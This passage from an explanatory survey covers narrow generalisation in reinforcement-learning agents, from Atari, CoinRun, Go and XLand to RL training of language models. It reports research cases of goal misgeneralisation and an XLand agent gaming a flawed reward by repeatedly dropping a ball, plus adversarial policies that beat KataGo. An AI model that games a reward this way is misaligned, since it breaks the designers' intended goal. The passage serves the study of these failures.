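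Delfosse and colleagues tested a PPO agent in a version of Ms. Pac-Man with a different maze but the same colours, and its score fell from 2,312 to 456. They conclude that the agent was following a remembered pattern and had not learned to navigate. An agent trained in the new maze scored 2,228, which shows that this maze was not much harder to learn and that the first agent lacked experience of other mazes. People's scores in the volunteer study also fell when the maze changed, but only by about a third.

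### Do agents that see objects do better?

An agent that receives objects instead of pixels doesn't have to learn that a red ball is still a ball. This protects it from changes of colour, but often not from changes to how the game works. Delfosse and Blüml removed the dangers from Kangaroo and the enemies from Seaquest, and every object-based agent they tested scored zero in both games. When they swapped the fighters' starting positions in Boxing, several object-based agents did worse than the pixel-based agent, PPO. PPO's score fell from 99 to 57, while the score of an object-based agent with simple masks fell from 96 to −65.

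The most promising results came from ScoBots, which first compute concepts that people can read, such as the distance between two objects, and then choose an action. Their score went from 16 in the original Pong to 17 in lazy Pong, and from 30 in the original Freeway to 41 with stopped cars. The agent with a plain list of object properties did as well in both original games but fell to −20 in lazy Pong and 0 in Freeway with stopped cars. However, ScoBots were often weaker in the original games, scoring 21 in Breakout compared with PPO's 391.

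The way an agent represents positions may explain part of the difference. In the game Asterix, suppose the player is at row 1, column 0, and a cauldron that it should collect is at row 1, column 5. Later, the player is at (3, 4) and the cauldron at (3, 9). The right move is the same both times, but an agent that uses screen coordinates receives different numbers and has to learn the move twice. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by subtracting the player's position from every object's:

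relative position of object i = pᵢ − p_player

Derstroff and colleagues trained two agents on 13 Atari games and tested them on HackAtari's altered versions. The agents differed only in that one used screen coordinates and the other used relative coordinates. The agent with screen coordinates lost 30% of its score on the altered games, and the one with relative coordinates lost 4%. The agent with relative coordinates was also better at the original games. It scored 1.10 on a scale where random play is 0 and a human tester is 1, compared with 0.54 for the agent with screen coordinates and 0.69 for one that used pixels.

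Part of this robustness comes from the subtraction, which cancels any shift that moves the whole scene. The agents also read object positions from the console's memory, so they never had to recognise anything on the screen. The researchers had to choose which object to measure from. Relative coordinates don't remove the shortcut in Pong, because the opponent's position relative to the agent's paddle still predicts where the ball is, and an agent could learn to rely on it.

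### Breakout and CoinRun before HackAtari

In 2017, *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues) had already reported the same kind of failure in agents trained on Breakout, which did much worse when the paddle was slightly higher on the screen. The goal and the look of the objects had not changed, which suggests that the agents lacked experience of meeting the ball at any other height. The paper's alternative system learned rules about how objects affect one another and used them to plan, and it coped with the new position. But it was also given the objects already identified, so the comparison doesn't show whether the rules, the planning or the cleaner input made the difference.

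In CoinRun, the evidence suggests that agents failed because of the goal they had learned. Langosco and colleagues' agents kept running to the end of the level after the coin had moved, but they still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, so they could see and move well enough. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels, agents missed it much less often. The earlier agents therefore seem to have ignored the coin because, in their training levels, reaching it was always the same as reaching the end.

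### Superhuman Go programs

Even when the rules of Go stay fixed, an opponent can lead a program into positions it has never learned to handle. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an attacker trained against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacker won more than 97% of its games while KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. It won by steering the game towards unusual positions in which KataGo made serious blunders, rather than by being good at Go in general. Human experts could learn to do the same.

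The best of the three explanations for KataGo's loss seems to be lack of experience. Two strong programs, or one program playing against itself, rarely produce the positions used in the attack, so KataGo had little practice at judging them. It receives the exact position of every stone, so it can't have misread the board in the way an Atari agent misreads a red ball. There is also no sign that it was pursuing the wrong goal, since it had trained to win and the attack made it lose.

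Practice against known attacks did not fix this weakness. In 2024, Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, including training on positions from known attacks. Some of the defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three.

The Go attack is a harsher test than HackAtari because Wang and colleagues trained their attacker to find its victim's weaknesses, whereas people choose HackAtari's changes without searching for the ones that hurt a particular agent most. A program could do well against almost every ordinary opponent and still lose to such an attacker.

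### Were the agents ever asked to generalise?

One objection is that the Atari agents did what they were trained to do, since they practised one version of a game and were never rewarded for playing another. The retraining results partly support this. PPO could win lazy Pong, navigate a different maze and box with one arm after training on those versions, so its earlier failures on them were due more to what it had practised than to limits on what the algorithm can learn.

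The objection also weakens the comparison in the title of Delfosse and Blüml's paper. The volunteers had never practised the altered games either, but they had years of experience with balls, roads and ladders, while each agent had seen only one game. The experiment compares trained policies with experienced people, which isn't enough to show how far the underlying learning methods are from human intelligence.

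But agents trained without variation don't always fail when the game changes. IMPALA also trained only on the original games, yet its score in lazy Pong fell only from 9 to 6, while DQN's fell from 19 to −15. With the cars in Freeway stopped, IMPALA scored 35 and DQN scored 0. IMPALA's advantage didn't extend to every game, since it scored zero in the altered versions of Kangaroo, Seaquest and Bank Heist. It also differs from DQN in several ways, so we can't tell from these scores which difference helped. They do show that two agents can do well at the same fixed game even though one has learned a much narrower policy.

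The objection applies even less to CoinRun and Go. Langosco and colleagues' agents had trained on many different levels, and KataGo had played an enormous variety of games against itself. Their training required them to generalise, but not to levels where the coin had been moved or to the positions the attacker set up.

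## How far does training on many varied tasks help?

An agent trained on one Ms. Pac-Man maze did badly in another. The obvious response is to train one agent on many mazes. This doesn't require a new learning algorithm, but it takes far more levels than people can make by hand, so researchers write programs to generate them.

In procedural generation, a program builds each level from a series of random choices. In CoinRun, the level's seed determines all these choices. The generator first picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

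### How many levels close the gap?

For *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, researchers at OpenAI trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and one more on an unlimited supply. Every agent practised for 256 million steps. With the unlimited supply, that was enough for about two million different levels. An agent with 100 levels would have played each of them roughly 20,000 times. The researchers repeated the experiment with five different training sets and two sizes of network, and measured the share of levels the agents solved:

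| Training levels | Smaller network: training → unseen | Larger network: training → unseen |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5% → 66.8% | 99.4% → 66.6% |
| 1,000 | 95.7% → 72.5% | 97.7% → 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 90.2% → 78.4% | 97.7% → 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 89.2% → 87.6% | 98.0% → 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 90.9% → 90.0% | 98.1% → 98.3% |

When trained on 100 levels, the agents solved nearly all of them but failed a third of the new ones. With 4,000 training levels, the gap between performance on training levels and new levels fell to about two percentage points for the larger network but was still 12 for the smaller one. The number of levels an agent needs also depends on the game. In a maze game where the agent could see only its immediate surroundings and had to remember where it had been, the gap was still 12 points with 16,000 levels and disappeared only at 128,000.

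Adding noise is an easier way to vary an agent's experience. When an agent trained on 500 CoinRun levels, making some of its actions random improved its score on new levels more than any of the standard methods for preventing overfitting in image classifiers did. But in another group's maze experiments, which the paper cites, sticky actions and random starting positions often failed to stop agents from memorising levels. Even with noise, an agent can learn the layout of each maze.

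In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) extended the level-count experiment to the 16 Procgen games, with 100 to 100,000 training levels per game. Agents overfitted to small training sets in almost every game, and closing the gap between training and test performance took as many as 10,000 levels.

Cobbe and colleagues also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, as in an ordinary Atari game. An agent moved on to the next level only after completing the current one, and a failure sent it back to the start. In most of the games, agents became competent at the first several levels. But tests on shuffled levels showed that the agents had learned almost nothing that worked on other levels. They had rarely got past the twentieth level in training, so they had seen very little variety, however long the sequence was.

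In many of the games, adding levels eventually raised the score on the training levels too, even though a larger training set is usually harder to fit. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that the easier levels teach skills that the agent needs for the harder ones. In eight of the games, they also trained an agent on only a single difficult level. The agent scored zero after 200 million steps, because random play almost never reached a reward. Agents in Kangaroo without its monkeys had the same problem. Variety can therefore help an agent to learn a task at all, as well as to generalise.

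### Choosing levels by regret

Domain randomisation applies the same idea to the settings of a simulator. The designer lists the settings that might differ in the real world, such as friction or lighting, and gives each one a range. At the start of every episode, the program draws a random value for each setting, and the training objective is the policy's average reward over the draws. Roboticists use this method to prepare policies trained in simulation for real machines.

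Randomly generated levels seldom contain structures such as long walls. If each square of a grid has a 25% chance of containing a block, a particular wall ten squares long will appear in about one level in a million. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) trained agents to find a goal among randomly placed blocks. The agents coped well with numbers of blocks outside the training range, but they never reached the goal in two human-designed mazes.

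A generator could instead look for the levels where the agent scores lowest. However, the easiest way to do that is to wall in the goal, which teaches the agent nothing. Dennis and colleagues avoid this by having the generator look for high regret:

regret = best achievable return − agent's return

Suppose the generator can choose between three levels:

| Level | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
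|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Winding corridor | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Goal walled in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that minimises the agent's return could produce the walled-in goal, while one that maximises regret would produce the corridor, where the agent has the most to learn.

Nobody knows the best achievable return in a newly generated level, so their method, PAIRED, trains a second agent to estimate it. Each round of training has four steps:

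1. The generator places the starting point, the goal and then the blocks, one at a time.
2. Both agents attempt the level several times.
3. The program estimates regret as the second agent's best return minus the first agent's average return.
4. Training rewards the generator and the second agent for high regret, and the first agent for low regret.

Quick solutions earn more, so regret is highest on the easiest levels that the second agent can solve and the first can't. Once the first agent learns to solve them, the generator has to find harder ones. PAIRED therefore produces an automatic curriculum, in which the tasks change with the learner's ability without a person scheduling them.

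PAIRED agents reached the goal in 40% of trials in one of the hand-designed mazes and 18% in the other. Agents trained against the score-minimising generator reached it in 10% and 0%. Each figure comes from only 50 trials, so 18% is nine successes. The PAIRED agents still failed most of the time, but they had learned something about mazes even though their generator was not explicitly trained to build them.

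Dennis and colleagues prove that a policy with the lowest possible worst-case regret will succeed on every solvable level, as long as some policy can do this and any success is worth clearly more than any failure. Training may not find that policy, because three networks that learn against each other don't always converge. Also, if both agents fail a solvable level, its estimated regret is zero, so the generator gets no reward for choosing it.

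### Varying the goal as well as the level

In CoinRun and PAIRED, the layout changes but the agent always has the same job. *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes DeepMind's XLand, which also varies the job. Each XLand task combines a 3D world, a goal for each player and a set of policies for the other players. Each goal combines simple conditions, as in "hold a purple sphere while near a yellow one, or see an opponent". The agent receives its goal as an input and earns one point for every time step in which the goal is met, up to 900 per episode.

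Most randomly generated tasks are too easy or too hard to learn from. Before using a task for training, the system therefore makes ten attempts at it with the agent and ten with a policy that acts at random. It accepts the task only if all of these are true:

- The agent seldom achieves a high score.
- The agent usually beats the random policy by some margin.
- The random policy scores poorly.

When Stooke and colleagues removed only this filter, the agent's score at the 10th percentile of tasks, which reflects performance on its weaker tasks, fell by about 65%. The filter's thresholds also changed during training. The system trained several agents at once, each with its own thresholds, and sometimes replaced one agent with a slightly altered copy of another. In the later stages, it did so only if the agent being copied scored at least as well as the one it replaced at the 10th, 20th and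 50th percentiles, and better at one of them. An agent therefore couldn't replace another by excelling at half of the tasks and neglecting the rest.

The final test used 11,746 tasks, with worlds and games kept out of training. The best agent earned some reward in 95% of them, and Stooke and colleagues found that the others were impossible. However, one point out of 900 is enough to count as some reward. The agent's median score was 112% of a reference value, but that value came from the best combination of earlier agents, so a score above 100% doesn't mean the agent was close to perfect. The results are clearer for 42 tasks that people designed, including versions of hide and seek and capture the flag. The agent averaged 585 points, which is at least 65% of what the best possible policy would score.

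Some of the hand-designed tasks broke rules that the generator followed. For example, training worlds always had a ramp to any higher floor. In one test without a ramp, the agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab in place with a gadget and walked up it. This is a single recorded example, and Stooke and colleagues acknowledge that the agent may just throw objects when nothing else works. The agent failed on tasks that needed several ramps.

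The training worlds also never contained a pit with no way out. When the researchers put one between the agent and its target, the agent fell in. Stepping into a hole had never lowered its reward much in training, and more worlds from the same generator would not have changed that, just as more CoinRun levels would not have taught an agent to look for the coin.

When a broad policy fails at a new task, it can still be a good starting point for learning it. Stooke and colleagues gave the agent about 30 minutes of extra training on each of several hand-designed tasks, and its average score rose from 39% to 77% of the maximum. New agents trained for the same 30 minutes averaged 9% and in most cases earned nothing. In one task, the agent had to lure another player onto a particular floor. It always failed at this before the extra training and consistently succeeded afterwards. The comparison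 leaves out the large amount of computation used in the original training, which is only worthwhile if there are many new tasks to learn.

### New games for a pretrained agent

More recent agents start from a model that has already been trained. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that Google DeepMind built from Gemini, its general-purpose AI model. The agent receives the screen image and a written instruction such as "Gather wood", and responds with keystrokes and mouse movements. It learned from recordings of people playing and then through RL, in seven commercial games and three research environments.

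When started from new saved positions in games it had trained on, SIMA 2 completed about twice as many tasks as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. It also outperformed SIMA 1 in two games it had not trained on, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA.

It's hard to tell how much of this improvement is due to variety. SIMA 2 had only one training game that SIMA 1 lacked, so most of the improvement must have other causes, such as Gemini, the larger role of reasoning or the added RL. Gemini had also learned about Minecraft from the internet. ASKA is a cleaner test because it only came out in 2024, but it involves gathering, crafting and building, which SIMA 2 had already learned from the training games. SIMA 2's ability to follow instructions in French and Mandarin can only have come from Gemini, because all of its gameplay data was in English. Measuring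 the effect of variety would require training otherwise identical agents on different numbers of games, as the CoinRun experiment did with levels.

*SIMA 2* also describes a way to rely less on human designers. In a new game, one Gemini model proposes tasks, the agent attempts them, and another model scores the results. The agent can learn new skills this way without human demonstrations, but it practises only tasks that the first model proposes and the second can judge.

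### When tasks compete

Training on more tasks can make a policy worse at each of them. In CoinRun, the smaller network's score on its training levels fell from 99.5% when it trained on 100 levels to about 90% when it trained on thousands. The larger network stayed at about 98%, so a single policy could handle all the levels, but the smaller network couldn't learn it in the time available. On Procgen, the same small architecture almost completely failed to train.

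The learning algorithm matters too. Cobbe and colleagues found that Rainbow, a descendant of DQN, at first learned almost nothing on Procgen. They suspected the varied levels made its updates too erratic. Averaging the updates from eight parallel copies helped a great deal, which fits that explanation, but Rainbow remained weak in some games for reasons they couldn't identify. The SIMA Team had a related problem. To keep Gemini from forgetting its language and reasoning skills, they had to mix the gameplay with the kind of data it was originally trained on.

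These results show that training on more varied tasks can lower performance, but they don't show that learning one task directly damages another. A network that is too small, or trained too briefly, would also do worse as the number of tasks grew.

### Which causes of narrowness remain?

Training on varied tasks works best against memorisation. A list of moves for one level is useless in the next, and the CoinRun agents trained on enough levels did as well on new levels as on those they had practised. Variety should also help the robot in the zoo, since a robot that has read thousands of maps is less likely to misread a new one. The policy that does best in training is then more likely to do best in new zoos too.

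Training on generated levels removes a shortcut only if the generator varies the cue that the shortcut relies on. Procgen varies the backgrounds as well as the layouts, so an agent can't do well by associating one background with one route. But the agent can still rely on cues that don't vary, such as the position of the goal if it is fixed, and someone has to guess which cues it might misuse. PAIRED searches for difficult arrangements of blocks, but it can't test the agent on locked doors if the simulator has no doors.

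New levels also keep putting the agent in unfamiliar situations, which partly makes up for its tendency to stop exploring once it is competent. They do less to preserve rare strategies, because policy-gradient training still favours the most common strategy unless some tasks prevent that strategy from working.

Training on many tasks doesn't fix a badly chosen reward. One hand-designed XLand task gave the agent points whenever a ball was off the bottom floor and the agent wasn't holding it. The designers wanted the agent to stop the ball rolling down a slope. An agent from the fourth round of training, which had already practised on an enormous range of tasks, repeatedly picked the ball up and dropped it, collecting points while it fell. Its successor learned to pin the ball against a wall with its body, which was closer to what the designers wanted and also earned more points. If dropping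 the ball had earned more points, further training would have favoured that instead.

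## Does reinforcement learning narrow what language models can do?

Unlike an Atari agent, a language model has already learned from text on almost every subject before reinforcement learning begins, and it can often attempt the same mathematics problem in several ways. Developers then train it on problems whose answers a program can check. Experiments have found that this training can leave the model with fewer ways of solving problems, and that it can also teach skills that carry over to other subjects.

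Researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The language model is the policy, and each action adds a token (a word or part of a word) to its answer. A round of training has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each problem, with some randomness so that the answers differ.
2. A program gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0, by comparing the final result with the known solution or by running code against tests.
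3. An RL algorithm makes the rewarded answers more probable and the others less probable.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). Lochab and colleagues analysed its drift towards common answers. The model before this training is called the base model.

### One attempt or a hundred

Pass@1 is the average success rate on a single attempt, and pass@k is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. For one problem, *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) gives the relation between them:

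pass@k = 1 − (1 − pass@1)ᵏ

Suppose a test has two problems, which the base model solves with probabilities 0.5 and 0.05. Training raises the first to 0.9 and lowers the second to 0. Averaged over both problems, the scores are:

| Attempts (k) | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.275 | 0.450 |
| 2 | 0.424 | 0.495 |
| 3 | 0.509 | 0.500 |
| 10 | 0.700 | 0.500 |
| 100 | 0.997 | 0.500 |

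The trained model does much better on average with one attempt per problem, but the base model overtakes it when each gets three. On any single problem, the model with the higher pass@1 also has the higher pass@k for every k. The averages cross only because training made one problem easier and the other impossible.

The reverse can also happen. If training lowered the first success rate from 0.5 to 0.4 and raised the second from 0.001 to 0.05, pass@1 would fall from about 0.25 to 0.225, while pass@100 would rise from about 0.55 to almost 1.

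Coverage matters more when someone can recognise a correct answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate a hundred programs and keep one that passes. Someone who wants a single answer and can't check it is better off with the model trained by reinforcement learning. Losing coverage can lead to the door-finder's narrowness if the usual strategy stops working, though the two are not the same.

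### Does the base model catch up?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better on the first attempt, but on every mathematics benchmark the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version in 128 attempts.

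Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) mostly makes a model more likely to produce answers it could already produce. This fits their finding that the trained models' solutions were not improbable under the base models.

With hundreds of attempts, a base model might instead have reached the right answers by luck, despite faulty reasoning. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest solvable questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23 of 25. They also checked answers from a harder competition, but for only about six questions per model. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, where a program has to pass every test.

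Cheng and colleagues cite *ProRL* (2025), by Mingjie Liu and others, as evidence that prolonged RL training can widen coverage, mainly on tasks where the base model's coverage was low.

### Mathematics training in two models

Cheng and colleagues, whose count of solution routes appeared earlier, investigated the disagreement by training Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. They trained another copy of Qwen on these problems plus 5,000 programming problems. Each run lasted 200 steps and generated 16 answers to each of 512 problems per step, about 1.6 million answers in total.

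They then sampled 1,024 answers to every test question from each model. Some of the results after mathematics training were:

| Test | Model | Pass@1 | Pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Qwen | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | Qwen | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | Gemma | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| BoxNet | Qwen | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% |
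| BoxNet | Gemma | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

The AIME results are weak evidence in either direction. Each year's test has 30 questions, and Qwen's coverage changed on only two of them. Of the two questions it lost in 2024, the base model had solved one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem would miss it in all 1,024 attempts about 36% of the time, so a question can drop out of the count without any change in the model's ability. If gains and losses were equally likely, two changes would go in the same direction half the time.

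The BoxNet results are more convincing. Each of BoxNet's 100 puzzles requires a plan for moving coloured boxes to their targets. Gemma solved all 16 puzzles that its base model had solved, though less often, and 14 more. On one of the new puzzles, it went from no correct plans to 749 in 1,024 attempts, too many to be luck.

A model can also lose coverage of problems that its base model often solved. In a programming problem about the differences between pairs of numbers, the base Qwen model wrote a correct program in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training on mathematics and programming, it wrote none, because every program was too slow. One of the base model's correct programs sorted the numbers first. Training rewarded code by the fraction of ten tests it passed, so a slow program could earn partial credit, which may have made such programs more common. After the same training, Qwen solved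 12 programming problems that its base model never solved, but no longer solved 22 that the base model had.

### Fewer routes, some of them new

To see how the answers themselves had changed, Cheng and colleagues took 16 answers to each of 240 questions from Qwen before and after mathematics training. Another language model grouped the answers by their main idea, without being told which version wrote them. Differences in notation or arithmetic didn't count as different ideas.

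The fall from 3.24 to 2.66 routes per question comes from this comparison, and the number of routes fell on all six benchmarks. On one question about differences between elements of a list, eight of the base model's 16 answers used binary search, six compared pairs directly and two sorted the positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

But 487 of the trained model's 3,840 answers (12.7%) used an approach that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On another programming question, the base model always compared pairs of positions directly, while the trained model used binary search in 11 of its 16 answers.

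These routes may not be new to the model. If the base model used a route 5% of the time, that route would be missing from a batch of 16 answers 44% of the time, so a second batch of 16 base answers would also contain some routes that the first lacked. The figure shows that training made some rare routes common, but it can't show how many of them were absent from the base model.

### Choosing a strategy and carrying it out

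Cheng and colleagues explain the mixture of gains and losses with a mathematical model that splits an answer into two stages. The policy first picks a strategy z for problem x, then uses it to produce an answer y:

π(z, y | x) = π(z | x) × π(y | x, z)

The drift towards common strategies described earlier takes place within the training problems. Cheng and colleagues ask what it does to a problem that was not in the training set. In their model, each strategy collects support from every training problem it works on, and problems that resemble the new one count for more. Only the strategies with the most support survive. If S is the set of survivors, the final probability of choosing strategy z on the new problem is

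π_RL(z | x) = π_base(z | x) / π_base(S | x) if z is in S, and 0 otherwise

where π_base(S | x) is the base model's total probability of choosing any of the survivors.

Suppose only a diagram solves a new geometry problem, and the base model tries algebra on 99% of its attempts, a search through cases on 0.9% and a diagram on 0.1%. If training reinforces only algebra, the diagram's probability falls to zero. If it reinforces the search and the diagram equally, the diagram's probability rises to 0.1 / (0.9 + 0.1), or 10%. The chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts then rises from about 10% to almost 100%, although the model has learned no new strategy.

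According to a second theorem, coverage at k attempts depends mostly on problems that a model solves about once in k attempts. RL increases coverage if it makes the strategies that solve those problems more likely, and reduces it if it makes them less likely. This could account for both sides of the dispute over whether RL narrows what models can do.

Besides the exact gradients and tiny penalty mentioned earlier, the proofs rely on other strong assumptions. The model has a fixed list of strategies, its internal description of each problem never changes, and it can fit all the training problems perfectly. The training problems must also be distinct enough that the model can adjust its choices on one without affecting another. The coverage theorem also assumes that a valid strategy always leads to a correct answer. The theorems prove that coverage can grow without RL inventing new strategies,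 but they can't settle whether RL ever invents one, because the list is fixed from the start.

A separate experiment supports the split between choosing and carrying out. Zhou and Li (2026), in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, used Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9. A program can list every solution, so they could measure what share of them a model found in 320 attempts. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, this share fell from 34% at step 50 to 11% at step 275.

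Zhou and Li then gave the trained model the start of a kind of solution it rarely chose, such as "4 ×", and let it continue. Its success rate with that kind of solution rose from 1.8% to 21.2%. At step 50, the model had finished such solutions only 11.3% of the time when given the start. Training had therefore made the model better at carrying out these solutions but less likely to begin them.

### Problems the base model almost never solves

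Like the agents in Kangaroo, a language model can't learn from a reward it never earns. If all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, there is nothing to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most require new ways of reasoning therefore provide no signal.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding small language models for producing one particular film quotation. Reinforcement learning raised the share of Qwen2-7B's responses that produced the quotation from 3.5% to 99.9%. Qwen2-1.5B's share rose only from 0.31% to 0.71%, and Qwen3-8B's stayed at zero.

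These models differ in other ways too, so the researchers also changed the starting probability within each model. Some training on the quotation raised Qwen3-8B's starting rate to 43%, and RL then raised it to 100%. When they trained Qwen2-7B to avoid the quotation, its rate fell to zero and RL could not raise it again.

More detailed rewards can help. Clay and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single AIME problem, which it initially solved in 3.9% of attempts. Its success rate rose to 10.2% with a reward only for the correct answer, and to 92.2% with partial credit for five intermediate steps.

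Clay and colleagues take this as evidence that RL can teach behaviour that is almost absent from the base model, but at 3.9% the behaviour was only rare. When they first suppressed the correct answer to 0%, the model never solved the problem, even with partial credit, although it relearned some of the steps. They also designed the partial credit around the known solution and tested the model on the same problem, so the result doesn't show that the model improved at mathematics in general.

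*KARL* (2026), a Databricks AI Research report on its own search agent, provides evidence that training can expand what a model can do on a wider range of problems. Databricks trained the language model GLM 4.5 Air to answer questions by searching large document collections. After three rounds of training on biomedical reports, the agent's best score in two attempts was higher than the base model's best score in 16. Databricks trained another version on BrowseComp-Plus, where the agent has to identify something from several clues. The training left out the questions that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, but the trained agent solved 37.2% of them some of the time.

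Sixteen attempts are too few to show where the base model's limits lie. It would often fail all sixteen on a question that it solves 5% of the time. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, the base models overtook the trained ones only after tens or hundreds of attempts, so the same might have happened here with more attempts. The agent did become much more capable within a practical number of attempts, and it could still solve every question that the base model always solved.

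### Do the gains carry over to other subjects?

After mathematics training, Cheng and colleagues' version of Qwen improved from 29.4% to 35.3% on a programming benchmark and from 54.3% to 66.1% on a planning benchmark. Its scores fell from 66.2% to 59.6% on following precise instructions and from 30.9% to 22.7% on using software tools. Gemma trained on the same problems, but its scores moved in the opposite direction on two of these tests, falling from 69.3% to 65.0% on planning and rising from 43.3% to 52.6% on tool use.

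Some of the losses look like changes in behaviour rather than lost knowledge. In one tool-use test, the model had to request five facts about axolotls from a database. The base Qwen model made one correct request and stopped. The trained version made the same request, but then invented further exchanges and repeated the request, so it failed the test.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, studied transfer between problems with checkable answers and open-ended conversation. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 problems or requests in each main run. In one run, a program checked the answers to mathematics problems. In another, a reward model (a network trained on human preferences) scored replies to chat requests.

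| Test | Base model | Mathematics with checked answers | Chat with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 71.6% | 79.8% | 79.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 58.5% | 82.9% | 82.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 4.3% | 29.9% | 61.2% |
| Arena-Hard (conversation) | 26.5% | 64.2% | 79.4% |

Chat training improved mathematics and programming almost as much as mathematics training did, but mathematics training improved conversation much less than chat training did. The gains in mathematics were nearly the same despite such different training data, so the base model probably had much of the ability already. On AIME problems, both trained models beat the base model at every number of attempts up to 32, although 32 is again a small number.

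The checking program was only part of the reason that conversation was poorer after mathematics training. When Yin and colleagues kept the mathematics problems but replaced the checker with the reward model, the AlpacaEval score rose only from 29.9% to 34.3%. Mathematics problems give a model little practice at conversing well, whatever the reward. Language models scored the conversations in these tests, so the results partly measure which responses such models rate highly.

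Transfer can fail between tasks that look similar. A version of the *KARL* agent trained only on biomedical reports improved from 66.0 to 85.0 on them, but fell from 44.7 to 42.2 on BrowseComp-Plus. A version trained only on BrowseComp-Plus reached 59.6 there but gained only two points on the reports. As in the game experiments, varied training produced a broader agent with only a small loss on each task. The version trained on both tasks scored 80.2 on the reports and 58.5 on BrowseComp-Plus, compared with the specialists' 85.0 and 59.6.

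### Learning from rewards or from examples

The main alternative to RL is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, often written by a stronger model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma this way on 40,000 mathematics solutions from the larger model Qwen3-32B. SFT raised Qwen's score on AIME 2024 to 63.0%, far above the 33.1% it reached with RL in the same evaluation. The results on the 14 benchmarks outside mathematics were much worse:

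| Model and training | Scores that rose | Scores that fell | Largest fall, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, RL | 8 | 6 | 8.4 |
| Gemma, RL | 4 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Qwen, SFT | 4 | 10 | 49.5 |
| Gemma, SFT | 0 | 14 | 61.2 |

Gemma trained with RL and Qwen trained with SFT scored lower on the same number of benchmarks, but Qwen's drops were far larger. Both SFT models scored zero on a yes-or-no test. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the models had probably stopped answering in the required format.

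The strategy-selection model could explain the difference. RL rewards any strategy that works on the training problems, while SFT reinforces only the strategy in each example. An example from an unfamiliar teacher can therefore displace more of what the student already does. This may be why Gemma lost more than Qwen, whose teacher came from its own model family. However, the SFT runs also used a learning rate 50 times higher than the RL runs, so larger updates may have caused part of the damage.

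Other comparisons also favour RL on unfamiliar tasks. As an alternative to its RL agent, Databricks trained GLM 4.5 Air on answers from the two specialists. Extra attempts at each question raised this model's score on the training tasks from 69.1 to 75.3, but its score on unseen tasks only from 59.4 to 59.6. The RL agent improved on both kinds of task. In Yin and colleagues' experiments, SFT on 5,000 mathematics solutions lowered the MATH500 score from 71.6% to 65.8%.

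Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can do better than RL at preserving or adding ways to solve problems within the subject being trained. Zhou and Li report that a model trained with SFT kept more than twice the solution coverage of one trained with RL. Yue and colleagues found that learning from a stronger model's solutions often widened coverage beyond the base model's, which makes sense because the stronger model can demonstrate strategies the base model would never have tried.

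RL's tendency to stay close to the base model also has limits. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) found that on tasks new to the base model, RL changed the model's use of language more than SFT did. RL only has to make existing answers more common when the model can already solve a task, but when it can't, the reward doesn't specify which words the model should use to reach a solution.

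### When does coverage shrink, and when does it grow?

The answer depends partly on when researchers measure. In Zhou and Li's PPO run, coverage first grew and then shrank:

| Training step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 0.1% | 22.8% |
| 50 | 5.1% | 59.6% |
| 150 | 32.3% | 45.7% |
| 275 | 28.5% | 38.5% |

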